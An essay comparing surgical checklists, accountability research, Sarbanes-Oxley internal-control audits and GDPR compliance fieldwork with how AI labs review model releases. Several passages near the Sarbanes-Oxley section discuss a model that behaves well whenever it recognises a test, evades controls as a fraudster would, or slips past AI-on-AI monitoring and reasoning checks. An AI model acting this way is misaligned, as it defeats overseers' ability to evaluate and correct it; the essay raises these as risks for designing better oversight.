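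A change in the patients may explain part of the rest. Orthopaedic operations, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, rose from 33% of the sample to 55%. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the list. But the trial randomised only five specialties, and patients within a specialty resemble one another, so it provides less information than if it had randomised each operation separately. It still deserves more weight than most of the literature. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, found that all of them used convenience samples.

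The margin of error in the Ontario result runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the result does not prove that the list is useless. It does rule out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, at least for Ontario's hospitals as they introduced the list.

### Why the same list produced different results

Some of the eight original hospitals had much more room to improve than Ontario's hospitals, which started with lower death rates and did about 60% of their operations on patients who went home the same day. At one of the eight, staff had given antibiotics properly to only 30% of the patients who needed them. After the checklist was introduced, that figure rose to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Missed antibiotics were a well-known and frequent failure that a reminder at the right moment could prevent.

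The result at another of the eight hospitals is harder to explain this way. Before adopting the checklist, its staff already completed all six safety steps tracked by Haynes and colleagues in 94% of patients, and that rate did not improve afterwards. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but nobody could measure how well teams performed them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, although Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not account for the fall in complications.

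How teams used the list could also explain part of Ontario's result. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, based on direct observation of operations, found that actual use fell short and varied by specialty. Urbach and colleagues point out that Ontario did not require team training before public reporting began. Lack of training is at most a partial explanation, though, because 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special intervention when they introduced the list.

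A programme in Michigan's intensive-care units aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters that doctors insert into large veins. Its checklist had five steps, including washing hands and removing catheters the patient no longer needs. Within eighteen months, the average infection rate across about a hundred units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) describe a much larger effort around the checklist and call the popular accounts that credited the list a myth.

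Nurses watched doctors insert catheters and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. If the doctor refused, the nurse could call the programme's leaders. No nurse did, but some got results by threatening to. Each unit wrote its own version of the checklist that included the required steps. Units reported infection figures every month, saw how they compared with other units and discussed their difficulties at large meetings. If a unit failed to send its data, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive. The checklist gave junior staff a legitimate reason to interrupt senior colleagues, with evidence and allies to support them.

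This explanation is plausible, but it was written afterwards. Two of the programme's leaders helped write it, and no researchers had observed the units while the programme ran. England's attempt to copy Michigan was a better test because researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 of its intensive-care units while the programme ran. The English programme reached almost the same infection rate as Michigan's, 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. But units still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part, so nobody could confidently credit the programme with the improvement.

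Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, observed 17 units in the programme. One transformed its practice, five strengthened work they had already begun, and eleven changed little. Staff in only eight units understood that they were supposed to use the checklist during the procedure rather than fill it in afterwards, and staff in only two always did so. Staff often saw the programme as one more demand from the government. On one unit, executives sent emails asking for missing data, and a senior nurse said the work went back to "just tick boxing". In the unit that changed most, the data showed an infection rate that shocked the staff. A consultant there had nurses observe both him and the junior doctors, and encouraged the nurses to interrupt.

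Imposed procedures may still work. England had made the main steps official policy two years before the programme began, and many staff resented the government's infection targets as harsh. Yet the first English units to join started with an infection rate of 3.7, less than half of Michigan's. The earlier pressure may well have accounted for much of the reduction in infections, even if it left staff too tired of initiatives to welcome another.

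The medical studies suggest that a checklist helps most when it covers a known, recurring failure and the team uses it to prompt discussion. The Norwegian researchers found no general improvement in safety culture, but operating teams told them they could handle complex situations better with the list. This is some evidence that a list doesn't have to narrow attention. Asking about unexpected steps gives a surgical team time to discuss problems that aren't on the list, while an auditor filling in a questionnaire alone has no such discussion.

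An AI lab can use a checklist to make sure it runs a known biological-weapons test properly. A checklist is poorly suited to novel alignment failures, but it can still require a meeting where the person who ran the tests says what surprised her. Whether the meeting helps depends on whether she can delay the release.

### Answering for the process or for the result

People also change how they think when they know they will have to justify themselves. *Process accountability* means answering for how one reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* means answering for how it turned out. Earlier laboratory work had mostly favoured process accountability, partly because people judged on results tended to defend decisions that were already failing.

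Welton Chang and colleagues, in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), tested process and outcome accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for process shared more useful knowledge, which improved the accuracy of people who read it. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

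This is a warning for a lab whose reviewers answer only for following a good process. But outcome accountability worked in the tournament because questions resolved within months and forecasters could learn from their scores. Catastrophic failures are too rare to provide that feedback. Suppose one lab has a 1% chance of a serious failure with each release and another has a 5% chance. After ten releases, the first has about a 90% chance of having had no serious failure and the second about 60%, so a board that rewarded clean records would often reward the more dangerous lab.

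The lab could score its reviewers on smaller predictions instead. Before a release, they could predict how often users will get past a safeguard, or whether an outside tester will find a behaviour the lab missed. The answers come quickly, and a reviewer who is regularly overconfident about them probably deserves less trust on the larger question. But good scores on common problems would not prove that a reviewer can judge rare ones.

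In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), Patil, Tetlock and Mellers studied the errors that process and outcome accountability encourage. Process accountability pushed people to conform to standard practice, even when deviating would have been better. Outcome accountability made them more willing to deviate, even when the standard practice was sound. Group norms also affected how far people went in either direction. A lab that asks its staff to follow procedure could therefore offset some of the pressure to conform by making it normal to challenge it.

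The precision of a rule also affects behaviour. American accounting standards once required companies to put a lease on the balance sheet if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's life, among other tests. A company that wanted to hide the debt could sign a lease for 74%. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of financial statements to classify a lease under either a precise standard or a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment that made the company's finances look better. Under a precise standard, people know how far they can go and can defend a choice that falls just within the limit, but under a vaguer one they have to consider whether an auditor or regulator will accept their reasons.

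This result partly weakens the argument that firm limits restrain motivated reasoning. A precise limit works badly when the person it binds can redesign the transaction to fall just below it, and better when that person can't easily influence the measurement. An AI lab has considerable influence over its own test scores, because weak elicitation lowers them. A vague standard is also less reliable without outside scrutiny. The preparers in the experiment worked in a profession where auditors, regulators and courts might question their decision. If no one can question a lab's decision, the lab can interpret "adequate" safeguards to mean whatever it has already built.

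### What a release decision adds

None of these researchers studied a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. They could all find out who was right, because the authorities had exposed the fraud, hospitals could count infections, and the forecasting questions resolved. After a model's release, the absence of a visible disaster may mean that the model is safe, that the dangerous situation hasn't come up yet, or that nobody has noticed the harm.

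The auditors in the fraud experiments had no financial stake in the case and no product team waiting for their answer. Reviewers at a lab may have both, which could make a checklist more valuable as protection against pressure, or more tempting as a way to give in to it while appearing responsible. The experiments also gave participants a fixed procedure, whereas a lab can revise its own framework when a release is at stake. Neither the auditing experiments nor an average over thousands of operations can show the effect of being able to change the rules. Evidence on companies' financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more relevant to that question.

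Labs could fill part of the gap themselves, since they have old models whose flaws they now understand and the test results that reviewers saw at the time. A lab could take those results, add a sign of trouble that its standard release template doesn't mention, and give them to two groups of reviewers, one with the template and the other with a blank page. If the group with the template missed the sign more often, the lab would have a direct estimate of how much its checklist reduces reviewers' attention. It could then repeat the experiment with pairs of reviewers who had to discuss the results aloud before filling anything in.

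## Sarbanes-Oxley: what the data on internal controls show

When a US public company finds a serious error in its published accounts, it has to restate them. Researchers can then check whether the company had called its controls sound while the error was in its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has produced two decades of such records. They also cover an unusual reversal by a regulator, which issued a standard that critics called exhaustive box-ticking, then withdrew it after three years and told professionals to use more judgment.

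Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies led to bankruptcies. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Until then, auditors had mostly regulated themselves. Section 404 is the most disputed part of the Act. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and give an opinion on them. If either finds a *material weakness*, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught, the company must disclose it and can't call its controls effective.

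Federal law had required adequate accounting controls since 1977. In *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) point out that Section 404 added only a disclosure requirement. A company may lawfully report the same weakness every year, and it is up to investors, lenders and courts to impose consequences.

### One control, from risk to opinion

Suppose a maker of hospital equipment earns $20 million a year, and its auditor decides that an error of $1 million would matter to investors. Sales staff earn bonuses for meeting annual targets, so they have a reason to record a sale in December even if the goods ship in January. The company's control against this is a quarter-end review, in which the financial controller lists the large sales from the last five days, compares each invoice with the carrier's shipping record and reverses any sale that hasn't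 shipped.

Management tests this control, and then the auditor does. The auditor first considers the design, because even a careful review would fail if the list left out some sales. The auditor then repeats some of the controller's comparisons and asks what she did when the documents disagreed, to check that she did the work. The controller also signs the list, but the PCAOB told auditors in 2013 guidance that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

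If the auditor learns that the controller signed the December list without comparing anything, the auditor then judges how large an error could have got through, whether or not one did. With $6 million of sales in those five days, an error above $1 million is reasonably possible. If no other control, such as a warehouse count, could have caught such an error, the company has a material weakness, and the auditor issues an adverse opinion on its controls even if every December sale was genuine. The accounts may still get a clean opinion because the auditor can check the December sales directly.

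### From exhaustive testing to the largest risks

The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 (2004), required auditors to do a great deal of work regardless of risk. They had to trace each major type of transaction through the company's systems every year, gather most of the evidence themselves and give a separate opinion on management's own assessment. The largest thousand US companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on Section 404 in the first year, according to a consultants' survey cited by Coates and Srinivasan. Palmrose (2010) was then at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, and recalls constantly hearing that the Act put American business at a disadvantage.

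This testing still missed some weaknesses. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies that had to amend their first-year reports to disclose weaknesses they had overlooked.

Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2007. The auditor now starts from the financial statements, considers where a material error is most likely, and works down to the controls that address that risk. At the equipment maker, this means spending more time on December sales and less on petty cash. Auditors may also rely more on other people's testing, scale the work to the size of the company, and use simpler methods than a full trace of each transaction.

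Surveys found that costs fell by about 25% after the new standard, and most respondents to a large SEC survey called the savings meaningful. Costs had already fallen by between 15% and 40% in the second year, before the new standard, as companies and auditors learned the work. Coates and Srinivasan also cite research by Rajib Doogar and colleagues, who found that audit fees under No. 5 followed each client's fraud risk more closely, which suggests that auditors used their discretion well, at least in deciding where to spend their time. Small companies benefited less than the PCAOB had hoped. *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that small companies still paid proportionately more for the control audit than larger ones.

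The trend in detection is less clear. Auditors gave adverse opinions on controls to 16.9% of the companies covered in 2005 and to 2.4% in 2010. Companies may have repaired their controls, or auditors may have found fewer of the flaws that remained. Inspections suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the decline. In 2010, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits by large firms and concluded that in 46 of them (15%) the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion on controls. The next year the rate was 22%. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits was probably lower, and an opinion based on too little evidence may still have been correct.

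The inspections seem to have helped. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2017 that when inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's control audits, the firm later charged higher fees and issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were misstated.

Documentation may also have increased again. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a cost study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports complaints from auditors and company representatives that inspectors were raising lower-level issues and demanding more documentation. One member of a company's audit committee said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, far more than the company's growth could explain. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed. This is one company's experience, and fees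 in GAO's sample hardly changed between 2019 and 2023. Still, auditors plausibly care more about what inspectors will accept as proof than about the wording of the standard. If so, a regulator that wants judgment has to inspect for it, which is harder than checking a file for missing documents.

### What happened on either side of the size cutoff

Most companies came under the Act at the same time, so researchers had few comparable companies outside it. The exemption for small companies provided some, because a company could put off Section 404 if its publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. A company at $74 million should otherwise be much like one at $76 million, so a sudden difference at the $75 million threshold is probably an effect of the rule. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

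In *The effect of SOX section 404*, Iliev (2010) used the cutoff to study the first year of compliance. Coates and Srinivasan report his estimate that the requirement raised audit fees by 86%, or roughly $528,000 for an average company worth about $135 million. Companies subject to the rule also reported earnings more conservatively, with fewer of the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. Iliev concluded that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

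*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that some companies near the cutoff temporarily lowered their market value to escape the rule, partly by reporting lower earnings. They were more likely to do this when the chief executive was powerful. These efforts would make companies just below the cutoff less comparable with those just above it, and could account for some of the difference in reported earnings. Researchers can reduce the problem by classifying companies by their size before the rule existed. *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation* (Diepenbrock, 2018) reported that fees also rose substantially at exempt companies, so a comparison across the cutoff understates the total increase.

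*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines companies that assessed their own internal controls without an auditor's opinion. The exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. The paper compares that saving with $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix their controls, and $935 million in market losses that were delayed because companies hadn't disclosed that their controls were ineffective.

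Adding the two costs together would be a mistake, because poor performance is one reason a company's value falls. A delayed loss is also partly a transfer, since people who sold their shares in the meantime gained what the buyers lost. The estimates also depend on identifying companies that hid weaknesses, which nobody can observe directly. But the $719 million alone is well above the savings.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies cover different periods. Iliev measured the first year under the exhaustive standard, when the work was new and costs were at their highest. Ge and colleagues studied a period governed mostly by the cheaper, risk-based standard. The same kind of procedure could well have cost more than it was worth in 2004 but been worthwhile in 2012.

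Other evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from making managers examine their own controls. Misstatements fell further at small companies that became subject to management's assessment alone than at slightly larger companies that also had auditors' opinions, according to *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*. The smaller companies may have had more room to improve, as some of the hospitals in the surgical studies did. SEC figures in the GAO study show that the average annual rate of material restatements from 2014 to 2016 was 2.5% for small exempt companies, 2.7% for mid-sized companies with audited controls, and 4% for "emerging growth" companies, a newer exempt group. These rates can mislead, though, because a company whose auditor tests less may discover fewer of its errors.

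Critics also argued that the Act discouraged companies from taking risks. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018) used the size cutoff to test this and found no harm to investment or other risk-taking. The question isn't fully settled, since Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that auditors' attestation may reduce innovation at young companies in particular.

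### How often a warning came first

A report on internal controls is useful to investors if it warns them before an error comes out. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts and were shown to have had weak controls at the time of the error. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness during the misstatement period. The rest had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported weaknesses fell over time, which is further reason to doubt that adverse opinions declined only because controls improved.

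In a later sample, the share of companies that reported weak controls before restating depends on which companies are counted. According to the American Accounting Association, 659 companies restated between November 2004 and 2010, and 134 of them (20%) had reported a material weakness beforehand. Some of the other 525 may have had no weakness to report, because reasonable controls can miss errors, but 314 acknowledged one in hindsight. Of the 448 companies that reported a weakness either beforehand or in hindsight, 134 (30%) had done so beforehand.

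More recent figures are close to this. GAO cites a 2023 study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella in which 34% of companies with unreliable accounts had received an adverse opinion in time. Dain Donelson and colleagues found in 2017 that auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28%.

A reported weakness carries some information, even though the reports missed two thirds of cases. About a fifth of restating companies in the larger sample had given a warning, while the share of adverse opinions among companies in general peaked at 16.9% and then fell steeply. Donelson and colleagues found that a reported weakness predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. But a 2024 audit industry report, also cited by GAO, found that such warnings did not predict restatements.

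Incentives help explain why companies did not report weaknesses they knew about. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed outside capital, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one after a recent change of auditor or management, perhaps because the newcomers had no past judgment to defend. Rice and Weber caution that their sample includes only companies whose weaknesses led to restatements, so the pattern may differ at other companies.

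*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that companies that had disclosed control weaknesses before restating their accounts faced more lawsuits and management turnover than companies that had not. Managers who had reported a problem could not plausibly claim that they hadn't known about it. A written warning can be used against an AI lab in the same way, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague risk reports unless the law protects candour or punishes silence more heavily.

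The 2008 financial crisis exposed another limit. Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on January 28 and failed on March 14. An opinion on accounting controls doesn't guarantee that a bank will survive, but investors could easily have taken it as a sign of health. Coates and Srinivasan describe two conflicting explanations for the lack of warning. One group of researchers found that auditors could not foresee weakness at banks, although investors betting against those banks could. Doogar and colleagues found that auditors had raised their fees for banks with riskier loans, which suggests that the auditors saw the danger. These researchers attributed the auditors' silence to the narrow scope of the audit report. If they are right, auditors had judged the risk but were filling in a report that didn't include that judgment.

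Financial reporting also improved in several ways after the Act. Restatements first rose, probably because people were looking harder, and then fell in number and severity. Auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24%. Companies that repaired weak controls reported more reliable earnings and invested more efficiently. Almost every large company changed at once, so many of these improvements could have come from the general shock of the scandals. Banks provide stronger evidence that the controls themselves matter, because they came under a similar reporting rule in the early 1990s, long before Enron's collapse. Afterwards, the money they set aside for bad loans matched their real losses more closely.

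### The rollback of 2026

Cunningham (2025) told the same House subcommittee that the Act had become a system that "too often prioritizes process over performance". Compliance still adds costs, though they are no longer enormous. In GAO's sample of 98 companies, total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when a company lost its exemption from the auditor's opinion. GAO says the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

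In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* explains that five overlapping categories of company would become two, one for larger companies and one for smaller, and only the larger companies would need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The threshold for being classed as larger would rise to $2 billion, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026). The share of public companies classed as smaller would grow from 64.6% to 80.8%, according to an SEC estimate published on Mondaq. Managers would still have to assess their companies' controls.

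The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but objects that the proposal turns a temporary concession for new companies into the permanent default for most companies. Accounting firms are also resisting the proposal, and they have more than $400 million in fees at stake (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). The research gives the SEC limited help because the best natural experiments concern companies worth about $75 million, and their results may not hold for a company worth $1.9 billion.

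The PCAOB is also loosening checks on auditors. It has proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended quality control standard in November, which takes effect on December 15, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

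### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Accounting rules define in advance what counts as an error. Recording a sale before the goods ship is wrong at every company, and two auditors with the same shipping record should agree about it. A novel alignment failure has no such definition, and an auditor who doesn't know what the failure would look like can't tell which control should catch it.

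Accounting errors also tend to surface. If the equipment maker records January's sales in December, January comes up short, and the company must either admit the problem or falsify more sales to cover it. An alignment failure doesn't have to become more visible over time, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could produce clean results for years. Rice and Weber could calculate a detection rate only because the misstatements eventually came out, so nobody can do the same for alignment failures that stay hidden.

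The contrast is one of degree, because much accounting fraud also stays hidden. Alexander Dyck and colleagues studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had no reason to protect the old firm's work. From the fraud that then came to light, the researchers estimated that about 15% of public companies commit fraud in any given year, far more than the authorities catch. An AI lab could create a similar check by giving a released model and its original test records to a team that had no part in the release. The new team might catch poor reasoning and weak tests, but it would miss anything that no available test can reveal.

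A fraudster can work around controls that would catch an honest error, and so can a model that recognises when it is being tested. GAO cites a survey of fraud examiners in which overriding existing controls was the main contributor to 19% of frauds. The equipment maker's review fails completely if the controller takes part in the fraud. A lab faces a similar problem when it uses one AI model to monitor another, or relies on a model's written reasoning to learn what it intends.

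Thousands of companies file reports every year, which is why researchers could find hundreds of restatements and a usable cutoff, but only a handful of labs build frontier models. A company can also correct its accounts, even if some investors never recover their losses, while a catastrophe caused by an AI system might be impossible to reverse.

The method transfers best to a lab's own safeguards. An outside reviewer can test whether a classifier was running, who had permission to bypass it, and whether the people running an evaluation tried seriously to draw out the model's abilities. The concept of a material weakness would be useful here because the severity of a weakness depends on what could have got through. A lab that monitors only some of its internal AI agents would have to report the gap even if no agent had misbehaved. One such weakness would also prevent the lab from calling its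 controls effective, so it could not offset two alarming test results with 48 good ones.

The financial record gives little reason for optimism about unforeseen failures. Auditors had agreed definitions, access to company records, legal liability and a regulator inspecting their work, yet about two thirds of the known weaknesses behind later restatements went unreported. A lab that assesses its own models has weaker versions of most of these safeguards, and its most important errors are harder to recognise.

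## GDPR: what fieldwork and surveys found inside companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley records show how often companies' assessments of their own controls missed a problem, but they contain little about how staff made those assessments. Privacy researchers have studied compliance work more directly by interviewing the people who do it and, in some cases, watching them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Like the new AI safety laws, it lists questions a company must consider and leaves many of the answers to the company.

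### Four duties that call for judgment

| Duty | What the company has to decide | How it can become a form |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Which measures suit the risk, and how to demonstrate that it complies | A folder of policies that nobody consults |
| Data protection by design and by default | How to build a product that uses no more data than its purpose needs | A privacy sign-off after the engineers have finished |
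| Impact assessment, for high-risk uses of data | Whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and how it could hurt people | A template filled in to justify a decision already made |
| Data protection officer | How much weight to give an independent expert's advice | A name sent to the regulator, with no time or access behind it |

The rules on the data protection officer are the most specific. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. The company must involve the officer early, provide enough resources, and let the officer report directly to top management. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.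 The officer only advises, and the company remains responsible for the decision.

### One impact assessment, done two ways

Suppose a parcel company wants its drivers to use a phone app that records their location every ten seconds and scores their driving. Monitoring employees this closely would probably require an impact assessment. The company would have to describe what it will do with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the drivers and say how it will reduce them.

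In the hurried version, a project manager opens the template a week before launch. Under "purpose" she writes "safety and efficiency", and under "necessity" she writes that the app can't work without location data. She lists one risk, a data breach, and rates it low because the company encrypts the data. She fills in every box, and all her answers are true. The data protection officer works two days a week and has eleven other forms waiting, so he signs.

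In the careful version, the officer joins while the app is still a proposal and asks what the company will do with the data. The operations director wants fewer crashes and better arrival estimates for customers. Arrival estimates need a position only every two minutes, and preventing crashes doesn't require storing anyone's daily route. The officer talks to some drivers. One points out that the app would keep recording through his lunch break, when he sometimes visits a clinic. Another drives mountain roads, where frequent hard braking would ruin her score. The company switches off recording during breaks, deletes routes after a week and compares drivers only with others on similar roads.

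If a high risk had remained after these changes, the company would have had to consult the regulator before launching the app. Six months later, a manager suggests using the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The officer reopens the assessment because the risk to drivers has changed.

Both versions leave a signed document with the same headings, so an inspector who only checks that the document exists can't tell them apart. The careful version also leaves a first draft that predates the design, a record of what the drivers said, and changes to the app. An inspector should be suspicious if a company has completed two hundred assessments and none led to a change, even though a good assessment will sometimes conclude that a product needs none.

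### Inside technology companies

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the American legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues that the hurried version is common. He applies Edelman's theory that companies' own procedures can come to define what a law requires. Waldman interviewed privacy staff, lawyers and engineers, surveyed technology companies and the vendors that sell them compliance products, and attended industry conferences. He doesn't report how many people he interviewed in total.

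Waldman found that the meaning of "risk" changes inside a company. The GDPR addresses risk to the people whose data a company uses. The privacy professionals Waldman questioned at two conferences all knew this, but a deputy general counsel told him that many of the programmes he had seen were based more on risks to the organisation, such as fines and lawsuits. At the parcel company, "the app would reveal a visit to a clinic" would become "a driver might sue us". Waldman accepts that talk of fines, which can reach 4% of global revenue, helps get executives' attention.

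He also found reviews that had little effect on the product. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead", and a former engineer said that nobody wanted to stop creativity. Both interviews took place in 2016, before the GDPR applied, so they show how an internal review can become a formality but not how the GDPR affected such reviews.

Outside review had a similar weakness. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Google to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme about every two years. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first report. In wording that closely followed the FTC's order, the assessor wrote that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers as evidence. The redacted passages may have contained more, but if not, the assessor added very little information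 beyond those answers.

Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) explains how sincere people can produce this result. It draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, which included watching teams design products and, according to Paul Ohm's review in Jotwell, 125 interviews. Waldman describes managers who moved budgets away from privacy, isolated privacy departments and placed advocates low in the reporting structure. Engineers worked on narrow problems and came to see privacy as somebody else's job. Ohm highlights what Waldman calls the "access trap", in which privacy staff object only to the worst proposals because they fear being excluded from the discussion. In the later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman adds that people who keep completing impact assessments come to think that privacy law consists of filling out documents.

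In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari disagreed, replying that "to conclude that assessments aren't working, I think, is a false conclusion". Waldman's method leaves room for that objection, because an engineer remembers the products that shipped and may never have heard about a feature that the privacy team stopped early. Interviews are good for learning how a review becomes hollow, but we can't use these to estimate what share of reviews are hollow.

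### Privacy officers in four countries

Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) reached more hopeful conclusions in an earlier study, *Privacy in Europe*, which compared large companies in Germany, Spain and France with those they had already studied in the United States. They conducted more than sixty interviews between 2008 and 2012, mainly with heads of privacy whom their peers regarded as leaders. Their aim was to learn what the most respected companies did, not to describe companies in general.

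France, Spain and Germany were then all implementing the same 1995 EU directive, each through its own laws and institutions. In France and Spain, companies organised their privacy work around detailed legal requirements for registering and using data, and largely left the regulator to interpret the law. In Germany and the United States, companies built their own expertise. Their privacy chiefs were senior and helped set strategy, and many companies placed trained staff in the business units that designed products.

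The German officers interviewed had standing inside their companies. All of them had regular contact with the board, and one gave each board member an hour of personal training. The law made them independent of management, and one said, "We have to be able to stand up against it." This independence let them tell executives how they read the rules and leave the executives responsible for acting on them.

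Another officer described helping to bring about a board debate on the company's internal rules for sending data abroad. The law required the company to protect only European data. Some directors worried that doing more would hurt the business, but the chief executive asked how the company could justify treating a customer's data less seriously because the customer lived in Nigeria rather than Austria. No procedure could have settled whether the company should do more than the law required.

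These officers had legal protection, but Bamberger and Mulligan think they became powerful only after a series of well-publicised privacy failures. Germany had long required companies to appoint an officer, and companies had often complied grudgingly by naming an outside lawyer. One interviewee guessed that more than half of companies still had no officer, and others said that some firms preferred an external one because a contract is easier to cancel. Officers also had allies in the works councils, elected employee bodies that German law involves in decisions about monitoring staff. At the parcel company, a works council could have raised the drivers' objections even if the officer had never asked.

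This research only partly supports the idea that open-ended law works when the regulator is active. The idea fits the United States, where the FTC used a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices to bring cases against companies. It fits Germany less well, because the authorities there mostly advised, could not issue binding rules and seldom enforced the duty to appoint an officer. Spain's regulator punished companies very publicly, but their privacy work stayed focused on formal compliance. What a regulator looks for may therefore matter more than how often it acts, since companies punished for missing registrations will get better at registering.

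Later work supports the broad pattern. Mulligan and Bamberger's *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* draws on almost a hundred interviews in five countries and again finds that privacy officers had the most influence in two countries with very different laws. According to the foreword of *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice*, a later comparison of EU countries confirmed the results for Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

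### Why both accounts can be right

Bamberger and Mulligan chose acknowledged leaders and asked mostly how their companies organised privacy work. Waldman spoke to many engineers and focused more on what reached the product. The contrast is only partial, since Bamberger and Mulligan told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same companies. Still, a single company could easily supply both accounts, one from an officer who briefs the board every quarter and one from an engineer who remembers a ticked box. Waldman reports a similar gap between privacy chiefs, who talked about earning customers' trust, and engineers, many of whom made privacy decisions case by case and put speed first.

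Both studies describe companies folding privacy into ordinary risk management, which both call "managerialization". Bamberger and Mulligan find it promising because it gives privacy a budget, senior attention and influence over products still being designed, while Waldman sees it as how a company's interests replace those of its customers. Either could happen, depending on who prevails when protecting privacy would cost the company money. Neither study counts how often the privacy officer won such an argument, which would be the most useful number.

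They also disagree about vague law. Waldman thinks it lets companies settle on a convenient meaning before any court has ruled. Bamberger and Mulligan think it gives companies a reason to develop expertise. American history provides a rough test. The management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies in 1994 and found that executives left privacy to mid-level managers who lacked expertise and reacted to problems as they arose. He blamed the vagueness of the law. By 2012 leading companies had senior privacy chiefs and substantial budgets, although Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to the FTC, campaigners, the press, state laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and the growth of a privacy profession. Under vague law, then, companies neglected privacy when few outsiders were asking questions and had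 developed expertise once many were. However, Smith's companies and the later leaders were different samples, so part of the change may come from which companies were studied.

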